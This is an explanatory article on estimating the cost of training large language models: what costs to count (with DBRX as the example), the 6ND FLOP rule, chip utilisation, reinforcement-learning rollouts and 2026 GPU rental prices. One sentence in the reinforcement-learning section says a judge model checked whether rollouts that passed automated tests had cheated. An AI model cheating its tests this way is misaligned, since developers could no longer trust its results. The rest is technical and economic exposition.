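# Estimating what it costs to train a large language model

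## What counts as the cost of training a model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developer trains it by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers inside it. People don't agree on what to include in the cost of this work. Some count only the computing that directly produced the released model, while others add experiments, salaries and data, or quote the price of the machines. Estimates for the same model can therefore differ tenfold or more, often without any arithmetic error.

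DBRX shows how this happens even inside one company. Databricks, which sells data-management and analytics software, released the model in March 2024. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told reporters that DBRX "took about two months and cost around $10 million", according to ETCentric's *Databricks DBRX Model Offers High Performance at Low Cost* (2024), which cites the news site VentureBeat. In June 2026 Ghodsi gave a different account to the technology newsletter Newcomer. Its *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI* reports that Databricks had spent about $20 million on the cluster, the group of linked machines used to develop the model. Of that, $4 million paid for the training run that produced DBRX, and the remaining $16 million or so went on exploration, downtime and the mistakes of an inexperienced team.

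The $10 million launch figure was therefore two and a half times the cost of the run and half the cost of the cluster. It is hard to say whether Databricks overstated or understated the cost without knowing what the figure was meant to cover.

### The model and the machines

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. A model with more parameters can usually learn more but takes more computing to train. DBRX has 132 billion parameters but uses only 36 billion of them on any given input, according to Databricks' launch post, *Introducing DBRX*. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which means that part of the network consists of 16 parallel sub-networks, and the model uses four of them for each piece of text. The cost of training depends more on the 36 billion parameters than on the 132 billion.

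Those pieces of text are called tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and developers measure their training text in tokens. DBRX was trained on 12 trillion tokens. The numbers of parameters and tokens largely determine how much arithmetic the training takes. Engineers count that arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication.

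Training has two stages. In pretraining, which uses most of the training text, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a huge collection of documents, and the training software adjusts the parameters after each batch. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The final run consists of both stages for the version the developer releases, and excludes all earlier experiments.

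The chips that do the arithmetic are mostly GPUs, or graphics processing units. Chip makers first designed them to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at once, as does training a model. A server is a computer that houses several GPUs, usually eight. A cluster is a set of servers connected by a network fast enough for all the chips to work on one model together, continually exchanging partial results. Databricks used 3,072 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, which makes 384 servers at eight GPUs each.

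Cloud companies rent out this equipment by the hour, measured in either GPU-hours or instance-hours, which are easy to confuse. A GPU-hour is one chip for one hour. An instance-hour is one rented server for one hour, so it equals eight GPU-hours if the server has eight chips. Databricks' cluster used 3,072 GPU-hours, or 384 instance-hours, every hour it ran. Over 60 days that comes to about 4.4 million GPU-hours, or 553,000 instance-hours. Multiplying a count in one unit by a price in the other gives a cost that is wrong by a factor of eight.

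Either unit measures time on a machine, whatever the machine is doing. Even a busy chip reaches only part of its advertised speed, a share engineers call utilisation. Customers generally pay for a reserved chip even when it is idle.

We can use these units to check the DBRX figures against each other. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks open-sources its own large language model, DBRX* (2024) reported that training took two months on 3,000 H100s and cost $10 million. With the exact chip count, that is about $2.26 per GPU-hour. If the $4 million had paid for the same two months on the same chips, the price would have been about 90 cents per GPU-hour, well below what H100s rented for in early 2024. The final run must have been much shorter than two months or used only part of the cluster.

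The launch post gives a rough idea of how much shorter. Databricks wrote there that the main process of building DBRX took three months, which covered pretraining, post-training, evaluation, refining and red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour). Three months of the whole cluster is about 6.6 million GPU-hours. If the $20 million paid for exactly that, the price was about $3 per GPU-hour, and $4 million paid for about 18 days. This estimate assumes a constant price and a rental of exactly three months, but it suggests that the $10 million was closer to a bill for a period of cluster time than to the cost of a single run.

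### Four scopes

Most disagreements of this kind come down to scope, meaning the set of expenses that a figure includes. Four scopes are in common use.

| Scope | What it includes | DBRX |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | Pretraining and post-training of the released model | About $4 million |
| All compute used in development | The final run, smaller and failed runs, idle time | About $20 million |
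| Development cost | All of that compute, plus staff and data | $10–30 million (an outside estimate at launch) |
| Price of buying the cluster | Chips, servers and network, bought outright | None: Databricks rented |

The narrowest definition of training cost counts only the compute for the final run. It is also the easiest for an outsider to estimate, because developers sometimes publish the model's size and the number of tokens and chips used. But even this definition can be ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether Ghodsi's $4 million includes post-training or only the long pretraining stage.

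The next scope includes all the computing used to develop the model. AI companies call their total spending on such computing "research compute", which covers experiments, failed runs and models they never release. A single model's cost is its share of that total. Ghodsi gave Newcomer two reasons why DBRX's share was so much larger than the cost of the run itself. The cluster was "not running all the time", and the team trained smaller models first and worked its way up because nobody starts a month of training on an untested design.

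The launch post describes some of these smaller models. Databricks trained one model of about 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of the new DBRX text, and another on only 500 billion. It wanted to compare the new text with the text behind MPT-7B, an older Databricks model of the same size. On the company's own suite of more than 30 tasks, MPT-7B scored 30.9%, the model trained on the full trillion tokens scored 39.0%, and the one trained on half as many scored 32.1%. Databricks concluded that the new text was at least twice as good per token. Neither test model was meant to become DBRX, but the results helped the team judge the text before it committed the whole cluster.

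People could reasonably disagree about whether all of the $16 million counts as a cost of DBRX. The argument for including it is that the final run could not have happened without the tests, and any large cluster has some downtime. But part of the money bought things that outlasted the model. Databricks sells model training to its customers, and it wrote that it builds models like DBRX partly to establish a process that those customers can use. Its team should also make fewer beginner's mistakes next time. The right figure probably depends on the use. $20 million is the better guide for predicting what a first attempt will cost, and $4 million is better for comparing the efficiency of two training recipes.

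It is also hard to decide how much earlier work to count. The three months of building followed months of experiments and research on data, and years of work on earlier models. In Interconnects' *DBRX*, a newsletter post published the week of the launch, machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert estimated the cost at $10–30 million. He called such numbers "artificially deflated" by what the company had already invested in previous projects. He advised teams starting from nothing to at least double the estimate, or else wait six months for the technology to improve.

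The $4 million excludes what Databricks spent on finding improvements to its training recipe. Databricks reports that a small DBRX-family model matched MPT-7B's score with 3.7 times fewer FLOP, ten months after MPT-7B came out. If that ratio held at full scale, a team using the older recipe would have needed nearly four times as much computing to reach the same quality.

Development cost includes people and data as well as computing. Lambert's estimate had this scope, since his list of inputs included the 3,000 GPUs, "lots of engineers" and probably some expensive data contracts. SiliconANGLE also reported that Databricks had trained on both licensed and public data. Ghodsi's later figure of $20 million falls within Lambert's range but doesn't confirm it, because it covers only spending on the cluster.

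In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a 2024 paper from the research group Epoch AI, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues examined four large models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and found that research staff made up 29–49% of the development cost. If the same shares applied to DBRX, $20 million of computing would imply a total of roughly $28–39 million before any payment for data. This is only a loose guide, because the four models came from other companies, some with far larger budgets, and Cottier and colleagues valued the computing as owned hardware rather than at a rental price.

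The price of buying the cluster is the largest of the four figures and the least informative about the cost of a single model. Databricks never paid it, because it trained DBRX on NVIDIA DGX Cloud, a service through which NVIDIA rents out computing (AIwire, 2024). If each chip, with its share of the server and the network, had cost $40,000 (an illustrative figure), the 3,072 chips would have cost about $123 million, some thirty times the cost of the final run. But a buyer keeps the machines afterwards and can train other models on them for years. Only the electricity and the value that the hardware loses during the run are costs of that run, so news reports that compare one company's cluster purchase with another company's final run are comparing an asset with an expense.

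### Three routes to a figure

Once the scope is fixed, there are three main ways to arrive at a number.

- The rental-price method multiplies the GPU-hours of a run by what a cloud company charges per GPU-hour.
- A daily record adds up the cost of the reserved chips (chips, times 24 hours, times the hourly price) for each day as the work proceeds.
- A component sum estimates hardware, energy, staff, experiments and data separately and adds them together.

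The estimation method tends to determine which costs are counted. Someone who applies the rental-price method to DBRX's final run is estimating something like the $4 million. A daily record kept from the day the cluster became available would have approached $20 million, because it would also include idle days and abandoned runs. Neither would include salaries unless someone added them, which the component sum is meant to do.

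### Who uses the figures

Teams that base their budget on the narrow figure risk running out of money. A team that raised $4 million after reading that DBRX cost that much would have been able to pay only about a fifth of Databricks' cluster bill. It might have run out before the final run, since most of the exploration comes first.

Investors need to know the development cost to judge whether a model's revenue can repay it. They also need to know the price of the cluster if the company intends to own its machines, because that money must be available before training starts. Cottier and colleagues argue that developers will struggle to raise enough for hardware unless investors believe the returns justify the growing expense, and they regard investment as one of the main limits on further growth.

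Training costs matter to lawmakers because they affect who can build the largest models. Cottier and colleagues warn that only a few large organisations can keep up with the rising expense, which may concentrate influence over the technology. Lawmakers might also want a bill to apply only to models above a spending threshold, in which case the bill would need to state which costs count. With a threshold of $5 million, DBRX would be exempt if the law counted only the compute for its final training run, but covered if it counted the compute for its development.

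When researchers use cost figures to follow trends, consistency matters more than completeness. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the final run for 45 models but the full development cost for only four. Estimating the full cost takes much more work and depends on knowing how many people worked on a model and for how long. A trend line that used final-run costs for one year's models and full development costs for the next year's would show a jump in spending that never happened.

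## How do model size and dataset size set the amount of computing?

The rental-price method starts from a count of GPU-hours, which developers often don't disclose. An outsider can approximate this count by estimating the arithmetic operations from the number of parameters and training tokens, then using the speed of the chips to convert operations into hours.

### Six operations per parameter per token

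Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. For every token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. Running a token through the model, called the forward pass, therefore takes about two FLOP per parameter.

Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to make the prediction better. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because every matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass. One measures how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. That adds four FLOP per parameter, for a total of six:

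FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the rule this way in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) describes it as the common approximation in later work.

The example is an invented model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 30 billion × 6 trillion, or 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP.

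D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's model Beam processed 23.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, but only 13.7 trillion were unique, because the company ran the code in its dataset through the model more than twice on average. Using only the unique tokens as D would have understated the amount of computing by 42%.

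### What the rule leaves out

In its attention layers, a model compares each token with the other tokens in the same stretch of text, called the context. These comparisons multiply data by data rather than by parameters, so a count based on parameters misses them. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, they add a fraction of that count equal to the context length divided by 12 times the model's width, the number of values representing each token. For a model with a width of 1,600 and a context of 1,024 tokens, that is about 5%. Kaplan and colleagues left the term out because it was small for most of the models they studied.

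Contexts have since become much longer. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts the computation for a model with 8 billion parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens. The parameters account for 45.0 billion FLOP per token, and attention adds 12.9 billion, a 29% increase. At 131,072 tokens, the same formula would give 206 billion FLOP per token for attention, more than four times the parameter part. This may be too high, because the formula includes a comparison between every pair of tokens, while a language model compares each token only with earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues' version gives half as much.

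Developers can also design models to avoid most of this arithmetic. In Beam, five of every six attention layers attend only to the previous 512 tokens, and attention made up about 2% of the arithmetic in pretraining. The estimate for the example run leaves out attention, so it probably understates the arithmetic by between a few percent and 30%.

### Why only active parameters count

In a mixture-of-experts model such as DBRX, each token passes through only a few of the sub-networks, or experts. The parameters in the other experts aren't used for that token, so N should be the number of active parameters. DBRX has 36 billion active parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion, or 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 132 billion parameters would give nearly four times as much.

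Counting all of a model's parameters, instead of only the active ones, causes larger errors now that models have grown sparser. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent models, including Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion per token, so counting the total would overestimate its arithmetic by a factor of about 21.

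Inactive parameters still use computing resources, because the chips have to store them, update them and exchange information about them. The FLOP count includes none of this. Tao and colleagues, who built training software at the Allen Institute for AI, saw their early systems slow down as they added experts, although the useful arithmetic per token barely changed. After they redesigned the software, three models with about 7.4 billion active parameters ran at nearly the same speed per chip, even though the largest had twice as many total parameters as the smallest. The number of active parameters is therefore a reliable guide to the amount of arithmetic, but it is a guide to GPU-hours only if the training software is good.

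### From operations to GPU-hours

A chip's advertised peak speed, multiplied by its utilisation, gives the speed it reaches in practice. This leads to a second formula:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

NVIDIA's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation it performs about 396 trillion per second, or 1.42 × 10^18 per hour. The example run's 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore take about 758,000 GPU-hours, or 31 days on 1,024 chips. This can also be expressed as about 95,000 instance-hours on eight-chip servers.

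The peak speed must match the arithmetic that training uses. Chips have a different peak for each number format, and NVIDIA sometimes advertises a "sparse" speed, which applies only when the chip can skip some of the numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion* notes that for one recent NVIDIA system the sparse figure is twice the dense one. Training normally uses dense arithmetic in a 16-bit format, and the 989 trillion figure is for that arithmetic. Using the sparse peak instead would halve the estimated GPU-hours.

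DBRX provides a rough test. At 40% utilisation, its 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP would need about 1.8 million H100-hours, or 25 days on the 3,072 chips Databricks used. Ghodsi's $4 million figure implied about 18 days at a constant price. The two estimates are reasonably close, given that the first assumes a utilisation and the second assumes a price.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to estimate training compute. One counts operations from the model's design and training data, and the other multiplies chip time by peak speed and utilisation. When a developer publishes enough information to do both, readers can compare the results.

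Beam passes this test once the calculation includes goodput, the share of a run's time spent on steps that end up in the final model. The rest goes to crashes, restarts and repeated work. Beam's pretraining took 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second. At an average utilisation of 18% and a goodput of 77%, that is 2.98 million GPU-hours. Reflection AI used 6,144 chips for 20.2 days, not counting 1.7 days when the cluster did other work, which is also 2.98 million GPU-hours.

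An outsider who assumed 40% utilisation and no interruptions would have estimated about 1.03 million GPU-hours, roughly a third of the true figure, even with correct arithmetic. For most models, utilisation is probably a larger source of error than the 6ND rule.

### What raises and lowers utilisation

Chips lose time whenever they have to wait for data. A chip's memory often delivers numbers more slowly than the chip can multiply them, and the chips in a cluster must keep exchanging results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that one common way of splitting a model among 64 chips has an overhead of 10–15%. Another approach assigns different layers to different groups of chips, which wait for each other at the start and end of each batch. With four groups, the guide estimates the idle time at 15–25%. On a cluster of 512 chips, assigning servers at random instead of choosing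 neighbouring ones can make a job two to three times slower, because traffic clogs the network.

The guide recommends aiming for more than 40%. Recent results vary widely:

| Training run | Chip | Utilisation | Speed reached per chip (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | H100 | 38–43% | 376–425 |
| Olmo-core tests, 13 billion to 1.2 trillion total parameters | B300 | 34–40% | 768–903 |
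| Beam pretraining, steady running | GB300 | 21% | 473 |
| Beam pretraining, average including restarts | GB300 | 18% | 405 |
| Beam, later training at 32,000-token context | GB300 | 13.7% | 308 |
| Beam, later training at 512,000-token context | GB300 | 7.7% | 173 |

The figure for Llama 3.1, Meta's model family, comes from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), which uses it to convert FLOP into GPU-hours the same way as above. The Olmo-core results are closer to a best case, because Tao and colleagues took the highest speed they observed for each configuration and assigned tokens to experts at random, which spreads the work evenly. When the model learned its own assignments, speed fell by about 1% in one comparison and 9% in another.

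Utilisation measures speed relative to a chip's own peak, so a new chip at low utilisation can be faster than an old chip at high utilisation. At its average of 18%, Beam still ran slightly faster per chip than an H100 at 40%. Part of the drop in utilisation at long contexts may also come from Reflection AI leaving attention out of its FLOP count, since attention could be a substantial part of the computation at 512,000 tokens.

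Memory limits can also slow training. During the forward pass a chip saves intermediate results that it needs again in the backward pass. If they don't fit, engineers can have the chip discard them and recalculate them later. In one of Tao and colleagues' tests this cut peak memory by a quarter and speed by about a fifth. The repeated arithmetic doesn't count as useful FLOP, so it lowers utilisation.

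Better engineering can recover some of this loss. Reflection AI made each training step 10% shorter by replacing a small routine that occupied parts of the chip needed for communication between chips. Its pretraining run restarted 103 times, and a typical restart lost about an hour, mostly because the chips took a while to return to full speed. After a planned relaunch with a set of fixes, goodput for the last fifth of the run was 92.3%, up from 73.2% before.

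Few developers publish this much. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training compute. In the Epoch AI guide, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models. At that rate the example run would take about 1.01 million GPU-hours instead of 758,000. The 40% assumption suits a model that uses all its parameters for every token and trains on H100s, as Llama 3.1 did, but it would be too high for a model like Beam.

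### How developers choose the two numbers

Before the 6ND rule became common, Sharir, Peleg and Shoham (2020), in *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, named dataset size, model size and training volume (the total number of tokens processed) as the three drivers of training cost. Model size is N in the rule, and training volume is D. Dataset size matters indirectly, because a developer with little text has to repeat it to reach the same volume.

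Three researchers at AI21 Labs, an AI company, used its own data and cloud list prices to estimate training costs, which now look small. One training run of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, cost about $2,500 for a version with 110 million parameters, $10,000 for 340 million and $80,000 for 1.5 billion. The researchers then assumed that a team would test two configurations and train each ten times, because results vary by chance. That multiplied the cost by 20, to $50,000, $200,000 and $1.6 million. For T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, they estimated more than $1.3 million for a single run and perhaps $10 million for the whole project.

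Sharir and colleagues knew of no formula for how much computing a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers have tried to supply one by studying scaling laws. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from the model's size and the amount of training text.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly but slowly. With enough text, doubling the parameters lowers it by only about 5%. They concluded that to make the best use of a fixed amount of compute, C, a developer should increase the number of parameters, N, in proportion to C^0.73 and the number of training tokens, D, in proportion to C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model more than five times larger but give it less than twice the text. Developers did train very large models on modest amounts of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion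 parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. They traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the earlier study's fixed schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. Runs that process less text do better with a shorter schedule, so the fixed one made small amounts of text look less useful than they were. Many of the models in the earlier study were also very small.

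One of their methods fits the loss to this equation:

Loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The next term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the last is the penalty for too little text. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows where the well-known ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from. If α and β are equal, the loss is lowest for a given amount of computing when the two penalties are equal. D ÷ N is then (B ÷ A)^(1/α), however much computing is available. With α at about 0.35 and B at about 2.85 times A, the ratio is about 20.

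If D is 20 × N, the 6ND rule becomes 120 × N², so doubling the size of a model quadruples the arithmetic. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections follow this pattern closely, with an estimated 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.23 × 10^22 for one with 10 billion, about a hundred times as much.

They tested the idea with a model called Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, though it rests on only two full-scale runs. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, cites later research in which the best ratio was lower for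 higher-quality text.

### Why small models now get so much text

Most developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. The figures below use published model sizes and token counts, counting only the active parameters for Beam.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOP by the 6ND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
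| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| Example run | 30 billion | 6 trillion | 200 | 1.08 × 10^24 |
| Beam | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 1,020 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The Chinchilla ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Producing each token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a smaller model costs less for every answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives this as the reason developers overtrain, and adds that overtraining pays off even more when users sample many answers to the same question and keep the best. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, advises developers to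 decide what running cost is acceptable, then train the largest model that stays below it on as many tokens as possible.

By the Chinchilla ratio, the example run's 30-billion-parameter model would need only 0.6 trillion tokens, which would take about 76,000 GPU-hours, a tenth of the actual count. Alternatively, the full budget of 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP could train a model with about 95 billion parameters on 1.9 trillion tokens. That model would probably predict text better, but each token it produced would take about 190 billion FLOP instead of 60 billion. After roughly 8 trillion tokens of use, which a popular service could easily produce, the extra computing would equal that of the entire training run.

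Overtraining also makes parameter counts a poor guide to cost. The example run needs about twice as much arithmetic as Gopher, a model nine times its size. Overtraining is also a drawback for developers who hope to save money by building on an existing model. In more than 450 experiments, Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that the more text a model has already seen, the less it gains from additional pretraining.

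### Why reinforcement learning breaks the rule

The 6ND rule works best when the training text exists before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of post-training, the model writes the text during the run. It attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a checking program scores the result. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. D depends on the number and length of these attempts, called rollouts, and no one knows their length in advance.

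Training a model on text it generates itself can take many more chips than the FLOP count suggests. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, counts two FLOP per active parameter for each token a model generates and six for each token it trains on, plus attention. A token that the model both generates and trains on should therefore take eight FLOP per active parameter instead of six. For Beam, however, Reflection AI assigned up to 1,920 chips to training and up to 8,576 to generating text, and during the run it used between 3.9 and 5.4 generating chips for every training chip.

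One reason is that generation uses little of a chip's computing capacity. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory but does very little arithmetic with them. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured utilisation below 10% on a single H100, even with an optimised server handling many requests together. A small model reached only 3.3%. These were audio models, so the figures are only a rough guide to text models.

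Rollouts also require the model to read many tokens, because an agent on a long task sends its growing history back to the model at every turn. The server can reuse its earlier computation on that history only until the parameters change, and Reflection AI updated them after every training step. Although the server reused more than 94% of earlier computation, the model still read more new tokens than it generated for much of the run.

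The cost is hard to predict because rollouts vary widely in length. Half of Beam's rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, but around 2% took more than an hour, and about one training step in five included a rollout that had lasted more than six hours. The company discarded rollouts that passed their deadlines, so it paid for text the model never learned from. Grading added to the cost, because a separate judge model could check whether a rollout that passed its automated tests had cheated. The tasks ran in isolated test environments on more than 20 additional clusters.

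Reflection AI used about 3 million GPU-hours to pretrain Beam, then roughly 7 million more for reinforcement learning, which ran on about 10,500 chips for four weeks. An estimate based only on Beam's parameters and pretraining tokens would miss about 70% of the total, even with the correct utilisation. For this kind of training, a daily count of reserved chips is usually more reliable than a formula.

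The 758,000 GPU-hours of the example run include no reinforcement learning. Suppose its developer added 10 million rollouts of 20,000 tokens each. At eight FLOP per parameter per token, that is 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 34,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, which adds less than 5% to the original count. At 5% utilisation for generating text and 10% for training on it, both within the range of the measurements above, the addition would be about 170,000 GPU-hours. If the developer also needed as many generating chips per training chip as Reflection AI did, it would be between 500,000 and 650,000 GPU-hours, or about 65% to 85% of the original count. Rollouts of 40,000 tokens would at least double each of these additions.

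## How does an hourly rental price become a training cost?

The example run takes about 758,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. The rental-price method turns this into dollars with a single multiplication:

Cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The training cost is the hourly rental price multiplied by the number of GPU-hours, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the price. Many estimates use $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the example run at about $1.5 million. The same run costs $1.1 million at $1.50 and $2.3 million at $3.

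### From a server's price to a chip's price

Cloud companies often quote a price for a whole server. In the summer of 2026, Amazon Web Services charged $41.528 an hour in most US regions for a reserved server with eight H100s, or $5.191 per GPU-hour, according to its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. At that price the example run costs $3.9 million, whether we multiply 758,000 GPU-hours by $5.191 or 95,000 instance-hours by $41.528. Multiplying the GPU-hours by the server's price would wrongly give $31 million.

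The hourly price per chip is the rental price divided by the number of chips, which is not always eight. AWS rents 16 of its own Trainium chips together for $9.532 an hour, or $0.596 each. It also rents a linked group of 72 B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip, for $761.904 an hour, or $10.582 each, whereas dividing by eight would give $95.

The GPU-hours in the formula should be the hours the customer pays for, which may exceed the hours the chips run. AWS illustrates this with a sample bill from March 2025. A customer reserves four eight-chip servers for 48 hours at $31.464 per instance-hour. The charge for the 192 instance-hours is $6,041, or $3.933 for each of 1,536 GPU-hours. The customer shuts the servers down an hour early and still pays the full $6,041. Only the operating system fee, $347 here, depends on how long the servers run.

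### Four ways to rent the same chip

An on-demand price is the list price for a customer who makes no commitment and can stop at any time. It is the easiest price to find and usually one of the highest. Google listed eight H100s at $88.49 an hour in July 2026, about $11.06 each, according to *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) by the software company IntuitionLabs. The company found prices per H100 ranging from $1.38 an hour on smaller clouds and online marketplaces to $12.29 an hour at the largest providers.

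A reserved price is lower because the customer commits to renting for months or years. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys these contracts, which typically require a quarter of the total price in advance. Half of the one-year H100 contracts in April 2026 cost between $2.10 and $2.70 per GPU-hour, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

Spot prices apply to capacity that the provider would otherwise leave idle. They are low because the provider can take the chips back at short notice. Spot capacity suits small jobs that can stop and resume. A large training run needs all its chips at once, so losing a single server can halt the run until it restarts from the last saved copy.

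Short-term blocks fall between on-demand and reserved rental. The customer books a fixed number of servers for a fixed period and pays in advance. AWS (2026) offers blocks of one to 64 servers for up to six months, which customers can book up to eight weeks ahead. The largest block contains 512 chips, so the example run would fit in one and take about 62 days. Databricks' cluster for DBRX was six times the size of the largest block.

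Even for the same kind of rental, the advertised price can differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals from smaller AI-focused cloud companies was $2.74 per GPU-hour. The median of 36 advertised rates that week was $3.53, nearly 30% higher, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

The table applies these prices to the example run. It also includes AWS's October block price of $5.970 per H100, from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated that month.

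| Type of price, 2026 | Price per H100-hour | Cost of the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest marketplaces and small clouds, July | $1.38–1.49 | $1.0–1.1 million |
| One-year contract, April | $2.10–2.70 | $1.6–2.0 million |
| Actual rentals, mid-October | $2.74 | $2.1 million |
| Median advertised rate, mid-October | $3.53 | $2.7 million |
| AWS short-term block, October | $5.97 | $4.5 million |
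| Google on-demand, July | $11.06 | $8.4 million |

The highest figure is about eight times the lowest for the same model, chips and hours. Neither end of the range is a likely price for a real run, because a developer renting 1,024 chips for a month would negotiate something below Google's list price, and the cheapest offers are often for single machines without the fast network that links a training cluster.

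### Why prices rose in 2026

Rental prices normally fall as a chip ages, and the H100's did for two years. SemiAnalysis' range for one-year contracts fell from $2.70–3.40 an hour in early 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025. AWS also cut its on-demand price for H100 servers by up to 45% in June 2025 (*Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances*, 2025).

The trend then reversed, and by March 2026 one-year contracts cost $2.00–2.70 an hour and on-demand H100s had sold out. The middle of the contract price range had risen by nearly 40% in five months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to a surge in demand for AI products, citing the rise in Anthropic's annualised revenue from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter. Popular open models and newly funded AI companies added to the demand.

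In January AWS raised the hourly block price of a server with eight H200s, the H100's successor, from $34.61 to $39.80, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. In July it raised block prices again, by about 20%, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). The H100 price for October is 15% above the summer price, so there was apparently a third increase. Nebius, a smaller cloud company, raised its on-demand rates for four NVIDIA chips by 17–21% on 1 October, as Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

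On 7 September the trading platform Ornn priced the H100 at $3.28 per GPU-hour, up 22% in a month. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributed the rise to companies renting older H100s because they could not get enough of NVIDIA's latest chips. Large customers had also booked capacity far ahead. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS had sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027 and part of 2028, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026).

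The newer chips cost much more per hour. The last column below comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name the index behind its figures.

| Chip | AWS block, US regions, August 2026 | Ornn, 7 September | Implied rental price, 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $5.19 | $3.28 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $5.97–6.87 | $4.56 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $12.36 | $6.75 | $9.52 |
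| B300 | $14.04 | – | $10.85 |

These columns measure different things, so the differences between them only partly reflect changes over time. But prices were also changing quickly. In the week to 28 November, the H200 reading rose 14.7% and the B300 reading fell 5.7%. An estimate that gives a price without a date is now hard to interpret.

GPU rental prices have become volatile enough that companies want protection against price changes. CME, the Chicago futures exchange, announced that contracts on H100 and B200 rental prices would begin trading on 5 October (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). A developer planning a run could use these contracts to fix part of its cost in advance, and estimators would gain a public reference price.

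### The customary $2 and a price of $14

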